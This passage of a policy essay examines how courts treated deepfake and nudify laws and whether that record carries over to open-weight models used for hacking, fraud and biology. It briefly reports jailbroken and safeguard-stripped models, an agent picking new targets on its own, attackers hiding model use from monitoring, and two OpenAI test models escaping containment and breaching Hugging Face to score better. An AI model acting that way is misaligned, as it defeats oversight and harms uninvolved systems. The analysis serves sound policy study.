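Prosecutors have hardly used these laws. Texas's has been in force for seven years without a widely known conviction, and the other states seem to have enforced theirs little more by the midterm elections of November 2026. One reason is that campaigns that make deepfakes openly can often comply. In October 2025, Senate Republicans' campaign arm posted a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer saying words that the real senator had given to a reporter for a written story. The video carried a small label, which is roughly what most of the state laws require.

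### The Biden robocall

The best-known election deepfake in the United States was a phone call that thousands of people received on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. In it, a cloned voice of President Biden told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. The calls displayed a phone number connected with a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was not involved.

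Investigators traced the calls through the phone companies to a firm in Texas. The magician then told reporters that Kramer had hired him. Kramer admitted it and said he had wanted to warn the country about AI.

New Hampshire had no law on election deepfakes at the time, so prosecutors charged him with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. His lawyer argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had refused to recognise it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count.

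The Federal Communications Commission had more success against Kramer, fining him $6 million in September 2024 under a law against falsifying caller ID. A month earlier, Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, had agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully. Lingo had vouched for the false number with the highest level of confidence that phone companies can give. When the jury acquitted Kramer, it was unclear whether he had paid any of his fine.

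Neither penalty depended on the cloned voice. The commission could have fined Kramer for falsifying the number even if he had hired a human impressionist, and it did not have to decide whether the message was false or political speech. The company that carried the calls was the one that agreed to pay, which fits the intermediary position better than the user-liability one. Open weights played no part, because the magician had used ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service that runs its models on its own servers and reportedly suspended the account.

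### Why California lost

Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as Mr Reagan, provoked the California laws with a mock campaign advertisement he posted in July 2024. It used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to make her call herself a diversity hire. Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label, and Governor Gavin Newsom said such an advertisement should be illegal. Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the two laws. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Musk's company X later joined the challenge.

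Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". His reasoning follows the usual steps for a law that singles out speech by its content:

1. The law applies to a video because of what the video depicts, so it is content-based and faces strict scrutiny.
2. The state must have a compelling interest. Mendez accepted that protecting elections is one.
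3. The state must use the least restrictive means of serving it. Here the law failed, because defamation law already covers some of the worst lies, and people can answer a fake by exposing it.

California's AB 2839 exempted satire that carried a disclaimer, but the disclaimer had to be as large as the biggest text in the video. On Kohls's videos it would have filled the screen, making the requirement close to a ban on them. In August 2025, Mendez (2025) gave the plaintiffs in *Kohls v. Bonta* final judgment against the law.

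The Electronic Privacy Information Center thought he was wrong and supported the state in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025). California's definition of deceptive content was a problem because it covered much more than content that might mislead voters about a fact, such as the date of the election. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, the related platform law covered anything that showed a candidate saying something the candidate had not said, if it was reasonably likely to harm that candidate's reputation or chances. Most political satire harms candidates in these ways or tries to.

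A ban limited to deepfakes about voting procedures, such as a fake announcement that a polling place has closed, might do better in court. The Supreme Court has suggested that states may forbid lies of that kind.

### Section 230 and the platform law

Earlier the same month, Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason, holding that Section 230 overrode it. The law required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users had reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Section 230 bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with that rule. Requiring a platform to take down a user's post, with penalties for leaving it up, treats the platform as the publisher.

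California appealed on 19 September 2025. HLLI, which represents Kohls, reports in *Kohls v. Bonta* that both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. X and the other challengers also argue that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, in case the appeals court rejects their Section 230 argument. Two civil-liberties groups, FIRE and TechFreedom, support them in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). The appeals court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

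Section 230 limits the states far more than it limits Congress. It does not affect federal criminal law, and Congress can pass a later statute, as it did with the removal duty in the Take It Down Act. A state that copied that duty word for word would face the Section 230 argument that defeated California in court.

For AI tools the protection depends on who provided the offending material. Courts have barely tested this, so the last column is a prediction:

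| Service | What it does | Did somebody else provide the material? | Protection against a state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social platform | Shows a deepfake that a user posted | Yes | Strong |
| Model host, storing a file | Offers a model that a user uploaded | Yes, the file | Probably strong |
| Model host, running a model in the browser | Makes a picture on its own machines with a user's model | Partly | Unsettled |
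| Grok, or a nudify site | Makes a picture with the company's own model | Hard to argue, since the user supplies only a request and a photograph | Probably weak |

Open weights therefore help some companies in court, because a host that stores a model for someone else has a good claim to the protection, while a firm that trains and runs the model itself has little.

### Minnesota's election law

Minnesota's election law is at least as strict as California's, and it is still in force. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared his video, challenged it. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and on 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, agreed. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for the suspension. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During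 Lawsuit* (2026), the court thought this undercut the urgency that such a request needs.

Kohls's challenge to Minnesota's law failed for another reason. The law covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. The trial judge held that his labelled parodies fell outside it, so he could not challenge it. The ruling gives parodists some protection, but it may not help someone who reposts a parody without its label, as Musk did.

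X brought its own suit in April 2025. According to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025), the company says the law replaces a platform's judgment about a post with the state's, and threatens platforms with criminal liability if they get it wrong. A platform facing that threat would remove anything doubtful. X also relies on Section 230, and this argument looks plausible because Section 230's exception for criminal law covers only federal crimes. Minnesota could answer that its offence requires knowledge or recklessness and is not aimed at platforms. The law had survived X's challenge as of late July 2026, according to Levy and Ortutay's *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech* (2026).

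The Eighth Circuit based its decision on Franson's delay, so it is not yet established that Minnesota may ban these videos. An older ruling by the same court weighs against the ban. In 2014 it struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false claims about ballot questions, reasoning that opponents could answer a lie with speech of their own.

### South Korea's ban before elections

South Korea does not face the same constitutional limit. Since January 2024, it has banned campaigning with realistic AI-made video, images or sound in the 90 days before an election. Outside that period, such material must carry a label. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $35,000.

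South Korea's ban applies even if the content is true or the candidate agrees to it. During the 2022 presidential campaign, Yoon Suk Yeol's team used an AI-made Yoon to answer voters' questions, which the present law would forbid in the last three months before an election.

The National Election Commission searches for violations itself and mostly asks platforms to delete them. It dealt with 388 cases before the parliamentary election of April 2024 and about 10,500 before the presidential election of June 2025, but referred only a handful of people for prosecution. Removal could keep up with the number of cases when prosecution could not, because officials could act on a post without identifying its author.

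These counts measure the commission's work and are weak evidence of its effect. Better detection software and a shorter, more heated campaign in 2025 would both have raised the total. The count also includes harmless material, because the ban applies equally to a flattering cartoon of a candidate and a forged confession. An American court would probably strike down a similar law for that reason alone.

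### Minnesota's ban on nudify tools

Minnesota's second attempt to regulate deepfakes began after a man made sexual fakes of more than 80 women he knew. He had reportedly not distributed the pictures, so he had committed no obvious crime. Three of the women testified to the state legislature in February 2026 and asked it to act against the tools. Jessica Guistolise had known him for over 20 years, and he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. The bill passed both houses by a combined 197 votes to one.

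The text is short. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* says that a person who owns or controls a website, application, software or other service must not let a user nudify an image with it, nor do so on the user's behalf. Its main terms are:

- To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to her.
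- The ban does not apply if the tool requires "technical skill", defined as substantial individual skill and judgment by a human in shaping the output. This leaves Photoshop alone.
- Nobody may advertise a nudify service.
- The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.
- The person depicted can sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages.
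- The law leaves Section 230 as it is.

MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the ban as a shift away from punishing the people who make or share the images. Texas had taken a smaller step in the same direction. According to Levy and Ortutay, a site owner there is liable if it knew the person shown had not consented, or if it fails to take the image down promptly once told.

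Minnesota's ban requires no such knowledge. Suppose Minnesotans send a company 100,000 requests to undress someone, and its filters stop 99.9% of them. The 100 pictures it still produces expose it to as much as $50 million in penalties. A court could set a far lower figure, but the company cannot know that in advance, and the law gives it no credit for the 99,900 requests it stopped.

The ban's wording is awkward to apply to open weights. Ding and colleagues read it as leaving out the underlying models, but the state could cite the word "download" against a host that offers a model built for undressing people. The host would invoke Section 230 in response. The skill exemption probably doesn't protect the supplier of such a model, because a user who loads a ready-made adapter and presses a button uses very little skill in shaping the picture, however hard the software was to install.

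### The argument over breadth

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It accepts that the state may stop people from distributing fake nudes without consent. Its complaint is that the ban covers much more than that, and it asked the court to treat the whole law as overbroad. A law is overbroad if too many of its applications are unconstitutional when compared with its legitimate ones.

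Part of the trouble is that legislators borrowed the definition of "intimate part" from an older sexual assault statute, where it means the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast of a human being. That definition makes sense in a law about touching, but in a law about pictures it can cover shirtless men and people in swimwear. Gizmodo describes one of xAI's examples, an AI-made picture of two governors, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.

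Minnesota answered in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The two sides disagree about nearly every borderline picture:

| Picture made with an automatic tool | xAI | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| A politician as a shirtless strongman | Banned, because the law has no exception for satire | Parody is not believable enough to count, and anyone can make it in Photoshop |
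| A clothed person put into swimwear | Banned, though people wear swimwear in public | She chose to appear clothed, and the tool overrode her choice |
| An adult undressed at her own request | Banned, because consent makes no difference | She can take a nude photograph instead |
| A picture that a user gets by evading the filters | The company is liable despite its efforts | The company can evidently detect abuse and has not stopped it |

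The state's reply about parody works well for the sumo wrestlers but less well for the strongman. A realistic picture of a shirtless politician is believable, and it may be satire precisely because he would like people to believe it. The state's argument about consent is weaker still, since the First Amendment does not usually let a government ban one way of making lawful pictures just because another remains available. Legislators could also have avoided the problem by limiting the ban to images made without consent, as they did in the older law on sharing private images.

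Minnesota's better argument is that the borderline pictures matter only if they are common. In 2024 the Supreme Court made overbreadth claims harder to win by requiring challengers to show the full range of a law's applications, not just a few troubling ones. xAI gave no figures for the lawful pictures it would have to block, but it did give figures for unlawful use. In its complaint, it said that in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and it counted 244 arrests.

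The state also argues that the ban regulates what a tool can do, not speech. It compares nudification tools to software that breaks copy protection, which Congress has banned and courts have treated much like lock picks. If a judge accepts that argument, the state needs to show only that the ban serves an important interest without burdening far more speech than necessary. If the judge decides that the ban depends on the content of the pictures, the state faces the test that California failed. Masnick takes the second view, which seems more natural, since nobody can tell whether a tool has broken the law without looking at the pictures it makes.

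xAI says Minnesota could instead rely on its existing deepfake statute and the Take It Down Act. The state replies that those laws depend on someone seeing the image and identifying the person responsible, and that more than half of victims do not know who that is. It compares relying on those laws to putting out buckets instead of fixing the leak.

### Three refusals and an unexplained order

In his *Order* (2026) of 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's nudify ban before it took effect, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. On 18 August, the day before Frank heard arguments, the US Justice Department filed a statement supporting parts of xAI's case. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the department took no position on suspending the law but argued that Minnesota had gone further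 than federal law, and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

On 4 September Frank again refused to block Minnesota's ban. He found that xAI had shown no urgent harm and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI had already changed Grok for users in the state, which made it harder for the company to claim that compliance was unbearable. Frank did not decide whether the law was constitutional. A few days later he also declined to suspend it during the appeal, as Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.

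On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit suspended enforcement of Minnesota's nudification ban while the appeal continues. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes the order as one sentence long and without reasons. News reports describe the whole law as paused, though xAI had asked Judge Frank only to stop the state enforcing it against xAI. Nothing further seems to have happened by early December.

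The order is some evidence that the ban will be struck down, because judges consider who is likely to win when they grant this kind of relief. But the same court ruled against Franson in February because of her delay, and it has not said why xAI's shorter delay mattered less. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) notes that xAI disputed the finding of delay in its appeal. The court may have thought three months was reasonable, or that penalties of $500,000 each were too much to risk while the constitutional question was open, and neither reason would settle that question.

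The ban was in force for two months, and no penalty under it became public in that time. For the women who testified, its main result was the change to Grok, which xAI made under threat of the law before any court had decided whether the law was valid.

### Open weights or speech law

None of these laws failed because an open model let someone evade enforcement. Kohls published under a well-known name and went to court himself. The platforms that fought AB 2655 are large companies. Kramer confessed. xAI runs Grok on its own servers and can change it for a single state. The laws would have met the same objections if every image and voice model were closed.

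Courts were rejecting laws against false statements before people could clone a candidate's voice at home. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and held that false statements do not lose First Amendment protection merely because they are false. Federal appeals courts then struck down a Minnesota law against false statements about ballot questions in 2014 and an Ohio law against false statements about candidates in 2016.

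Open weights matter more for the people who never appear in court. By 2025 CopyCop, a Russian-linked network of fake news sites, had moved from commercial AI services to its own copies of Meta's Llama 3, altered to remove the safeguards. After that, no company could close its account, and no label rule in South Dakota could affect it. Its location also protected it, because an American prosecutor could not have arrested the operators whatever software they used. Shortly before the 2024 election, Russian operatives spread a video, made with actors, that appeared to show someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania.

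Whether a model's weights are open could still decide a future case about a tool ban. Minnesota defends its law as narrow because xAI can switch off one feature for one state and leave the rest of Grok alone. The developer of an open model cannot do that and would have to remove the ability from every copy before release or publish nothing, so people everywhere would lose lawful uses because of one state's rule. Courts weigh how much speech a law burdens, so the same ban is harder to defend against a challenge from an open-model developer than against one from xAI.

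The state's account of the harm also fits hosted tools better than models run locally. The state argues that Grok distributes a fake as soon as it delivers the picture to the user who requested it. When someone makes the picture on his own computer, nobody delivers anything, so the state would be regulating what a person makes and keeps at home. The judge in *Anderegg* has already held that the Constitution protects private possession of some obscene images.

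### Are intimate images easier to regulate than politics?

Laws against sharing intimate images fairly clearly survive free-speech challenges. Between 2018 and 2022, the highest courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana, along with the highest criminal court in Texas, all upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. Some of them applied strict scrutiny, the test that AB 2839 failed. The outcomes differ partly because a candidate can rebut a false video, and voters may gain something from the argument, whereas a woman can't rebut a nude picture of herself, and discussing it in public brings it more viewers.

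The victory does not carry over automatically to fakes, because those courts relied heavily on privacy and a fake reveals no true fact about anyone's body. A defendant could argue that a fake is closer to a lie, and the Supreme Court protects many lies. Prosecutors could answer that a fake does the same damage as a real picture, that the law has long punished defamation, and that the fake identifies a real person who did not agree to take part. The prosecutors' argument seems stronger, especially for pictures realistic enough to meet the Take It Down Act's definition. But Strahler pleaded guilty, so his case did not test this, and the Act's other defendants were still awaiting trial when their cases became public.

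The Act is also more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge when it is applied to people other than the obvious victims. It probably would not cover a sexual cartoon of a president, because the cartoon is not realistic. A convincing fake of a president in bed with a lobbyist would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the Act's exception for matters of public concern applied.

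Tool bans have a weaker record so far. Minnesota's criminal ban on political deepfakes remains in force while its ban on nudify tools is suspended, although the subject matter would suggest the reverse. Both results come from procedure and could change with the next ruling. Older cases suggest that a state could make a tool ban more likely to last by covering only images made without consent, limiting the definition of nudity to actual nudity, and protecting companies that take reasonable precautions. xAI would then have far less to challenge, but the state would have to prove more in each case and would often have to wait for a victim to find the picture.

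## Does this record carry over to more capable open models?

Most of the record concerns models that generate pictures, videos and voices. The open models that worry governments most in late 2026 are language models that can write software, look for security flaws and answer scientific questions. Whether the experience with fake nudes applies to them depends on how capable they are and on what each crime requires besides a model.

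### How far open models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index of general ability, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in time by finding the day a closed model first reached the same score. That was 93 days earlier for Kimi and 177 days earlier for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model.

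Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *Open-weight models*, put the average at four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these figures compare released models, and companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

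Hacking is the best-studied dangerous skill. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the network attack. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Each attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed models it matched.

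In July the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the same attack with Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. The simulated network had no defenders and a deliberate way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected companies. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and Moonshot published the weights soon afterwards, as TechInformed reported.

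Z.AI was more cautious, releasing GLM-5.3 in stages in August and holding back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and it beat leading American models on one hacking benchmark. Epoch AI later placed it six to seven months behind the closed leaders in hacking overall, so the benchmark result probably overstated its ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the two-week delay with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security work.

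More capable open models are harder to run at home than Stable Diffusion. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 160 gigabytes, while a good home graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory. Most people would have to rent a server or pay a company to run the model. That obstacle doesn't last long, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models from a year or less before.

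### Fraud and intrusion in 2025 and 2026

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. SecureWorld (2026) reports 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses from online crime. The FBI thinks the true share may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A victim who spoke to a cloned voice may never find out it was fake. The figures cover every kind of AI, so they don't show how much fraud depended on open weights.

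Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) describes fraudsters using language models to write call-centre scripts and voice bots to make the first calls, so that human swindlers only talk to promising victims. Europol says criminals often rely on public models that they have "jailbroken", or got to bypass their safeguards. Some use unrestricted versions sold on the dark web. But Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that advertised its own independent model, was really using jailbroken commercial ones. Fraudsters can evidently do without open weights, though open weights remove the risk that a company will close their account.

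The most detailed public account of an intrusion with an open model comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 traced a campaign against more than 460 targets to a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, who gave orders over Telegram to an automated agent that used DeepSeek to decide what to do. In one session in May 2026, the agent found a flaw in the program Langflow, scanned 84 installations and found one that looked vulnerable, but could not get in. Without further instructions, it then searched for a more promising flaw and settled on one in the workflow tool n8n, but failed again because the vulnerable systems required a login. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

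DeepSeek's weights are open, but the hacker didn't run them himself. He paid for access through the developer's own service, so the company could have cut him off. OpenAI refused some requests and disabled an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign. Unit 42 thinks he chose DeepSeek because it had the weakest controls. Investigators found him through a mistake that future offenders may avoid. When told to share a file, the agent started a server that exposed his whole working folder to the internet, including his passwords for AI services and his list of targets.

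In September 2026 Google reported that a spy group it calls UNC6508, which it links to China, had apparently broken into organisations' cloud accounts and installed an open-weight model there. This let the group avoid monitoring by AI companies (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026) and use computing that its victims paid for (Ticong, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, 2026). Only the victims could have noticed, from the increase in their cloud bills.

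State-linked Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began to delegate routine work to AI, according to researchers cited in Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The timing is consistent with AI causing the increase but doesn't prove it, because a government can also order more attacks.

### What developers and institutes say about biology

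No one has publicly documented a biological attack, or a serious attempt at one, in which an open model played a decisive part. The concern comes from tests. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions two months later. Both companies could apply these safeguards because they ran the models themselves.

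Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to be as harmful as possible, a test that Kamachee and colleagues want every open developer to run. The altered copy stayed below the level at which OpenAI's own rules call for extra safeguards in biology. That was reassuring, but only about one model in 2025. On measures of general ability, the best open models as of December 2026 match closed models from roughly three to six months earlier, which puts them well beyond the closed models that prompted the precautions of 2025.

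Given this comparison, a developer who releases such a model without a biology test has no good reason to assume that it would pass one. The comparison does not prove that the models are equally useful to a bioterrorist, and UK AISI warns that its results on hacking support no inferences about other abilities.

Specialised models such as protein language models raise a separate concern. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of from text, and scientists use them to predict what a mutation will do. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at UK AISI, write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that such models could help someone design dangerous new pathogens. Developers usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough to share and modify easily.

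### What each crime needs besides a model

The crimes differ in ways that matter more to the police than how clever the model is:

| Misuse | Must anyone else see the output? | Does the victim know? | How many offenders? | Can the harm be repaired? | What outside service does the offender still need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes (NCII) | No, though offenders often share it | Often late, sometimes never | Very many, including children | Partly, by removing copies | None at home; a platform to share it |
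| Election deepfakes | Yes, many voters | Usually, since it is public | Few | Often, by rebuttal, unless voting is about to start | A platform or a phone company |
| Fraud | Yes, the victim | Usually, once the money has gone | Many, often in organised groups | Sometimes, if a bank can recover the money | Phone numbers, advertisements, bank or cryptocurrency accounts |
| Intrusion | No | Often months later | Fewer, but including states | Mostly, at a cost, though stolen data stays stolen | An internet connection, and usually servers |
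| Biological attack | No | When people fall ill | Very few | No | DNA, laboratory supplies and equipment |

The record on NCII transfers best to fraud. A swindler has to contact the victim and receive money, so he leaves traces with firms that keep records, whatever model wrote his script. In October 2025 police arrested a Latvian group that rented out telephone numbers to criminals. Its customers had used its 40,000 SIM cards to create more than 49 million online accounts. One operation therefore affected thousands of frauds, much as closing a nudify site's payment account affects all its customers. Europol complains that large platforms have less to fear from carrying fraudulent advertisements than banks have from handling the proceeds. A similar problem arose with advertisements for nudify apps on Meta's platforms.

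Intrusion is less favourable to enforcement, because a successful intruder does not need to show anyone anything. Some of UNC6508's earlier break-ins at research organisations went unnoticed for more than a year. Takedown duties would have no effect, since there is no image to remove.

For biology, most of the evidence from the earlier sections is no longer useful. Police caught Strahler, Anderegg and the others after they had harmed people or shown someone their work. A successful lone attacker would come to police attention in the same way, but only once the harm was irreversible.

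### An example with 1,000 offenders

The same enforcement success rate can be good enough for one crime and not for another. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse an open model, and that arrests and deterrence stop 90% of them, leaving 100.

If each offender makes fake nudes of ten people, the law reduces the number of victims by 90%, from 10,000 to 1,000, though the remaining harm is serious.

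Suppose instead that each remaining offender has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that none of the 100 causes one is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

| Offenders the law stops | Offenders left | Victims of fake nudes | Expected number of disasters | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% |
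| 90% | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |

The law reduces the expected number of disasters by 90%, just as it does the number of fake nudes. But a society can live with a tenth of the previous harm from fake nudes, while it may not be able to live with the remaining 63% chance of a pandemic. To bring that chance down to 1%, the law would have to stop 999 people out of 1,000, and no use law in this record comes close to that.

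### Why the real odds may be better

The example's result depends mostly on the 1% figure, which is probably far too high for biology. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, but its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax failed. It killed people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a chemical weapon. If each of the 100 remaining offenders had a one-in-100,000 chance, the chance of a disaster would be about 0.1%, compared with 1% without the law. At odds like these, ordinary enforcement reduces the risk of disaster by nearly the full 90%.

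It is unclear how much a model raises each offender's chance of success. If it made every attempt ten times as likely to succeed, the 0.1% would become 1% without any new offenders. A model might do that by helping with the practical laboratory problems that defeated groups like Aum, or it might do little because solving those problems depends more on hands-on skill than on advice.

Supporters of user liability can also point to heavier sentences. American law already allows life imprisonment for making or possessing a biological weapon, and it covers attempts, so police can act before anyone is hurt. That is an advantage over NCII law, under which nothing may be illegal until somebody publishes an image. But the penalty is unlikely to deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people, and hackers who work for their own government have little reason to expect punishment. Heavy sentences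 may do more to deter accomplices and careless suppliers.

Defenders can use the same models, and in one case they have. In July 2026 two OpenAI models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find information that would help them score better. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to contain the attack. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) notes that this happened while officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese models. The case supports the industry letter's claim that defenders need capable open models, but the support is weaker for biology because, as Amodei points out, work on vaccines is slow.

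### Models that never learn the dangerous parts

If the law can't stop enough people, the developer might try to release a model that is less useful to those it doesn't stop. Filtering sexual pictures out of the training data had uncertain results for image models. There is better evidence on how long the effect of filtering out dangerous biology lasts and what it takes to reverse.

The main study of data filtering in language models is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous biology from the training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computing and did little harm to the models' other abilities. Maiwald and colleagues call such filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but they also estimate that someone who already had suitable training text and knew how to use it could undo the filtering for less than $100 at current prices.

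Maiwald and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on protein models. They trained versions of the ESM-2 model, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filtered models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and the larger models declined more. Performance on other proteins hardly changed, so up to this point the results are what a regulator would want.

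But at the largest size, most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the family that includes influenza barely got worse. This may be partly because filtering reduces performance most where the unfiltered model did well, so the influenza result doesn't necessarily mean that the filter left a dangerous ability in place.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even the largest model recovered nearly everything after 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip, for $47 to $79. Recovery cost more as the models grew, which offers some hope for much larger ones, but extrapolating from 3 billion weights to hundreds of billions would be risky.

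A person with no training in machine learning could not repeat the experiment, so filtering would protect against them until a skilled person published a repaired copy of the model. *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in the user's request, so someone who already has the relevant scientific papers can get round the filter more simply by pasting them in and asking for help.

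A related technique confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for approved laboratories. This suits medical research better than filtering does, but as with filtering, the question remains how quickly someone could teach the public version the missing knowledge again.

### DNA orders, cloud accounts and security updates

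Payment firms could hurt Civitai because it needed them. For a biological attack, the companies that make DNA are the nearest equivalent to those firms. Someone who has only a virus's genetic sequence normally has to order the pieces of DNA, and a supplier can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. These checks work whichever model the customer used, and there are far fewer DNA suppliers than web hosts.

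Screening has worked less well in practice. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and received them from 36. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Suppliers improved the software, but some designs still got through. The United States has mostly relied on voluntary screening. A 2024 federal framework only told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

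Displacement is a worse problem here than with nudify apps. When a nudify site closes and half its customers go elsewhere, half the harm may still disappear, but an attacker needs only one careless supplier anywhere in the world. Screening therefore has to be nearly universal to provide the protection needed in the 1,000-offender example, although even partial screening forces an attacker to take more steps at which somebody might notice him.

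Cloud companies are a second possible checkpoint, because the largest open models need rented servers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Identity checks would help police trace customers who rent servers in their own names. They would not have stopped UNC6508, which used other people's accounts, and Europol reports that some criminal groups now run their own hardware to avoid such checks. Small jobs are also hard to spot, because a customer who spends $80 to restore a filtered protein model, or $46 on an attack with GLM-5.2, looks like thousands of students and small firms. The provider normally can't see what the customer is doing without inspecting their private data.

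The best outside control against intrusion may be to repair software faster. The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, as UK AISI points out. They can use the best closed models to find flaws before anyone can run an equally good model without safeguards. Mozilla did this with Firefox. After getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

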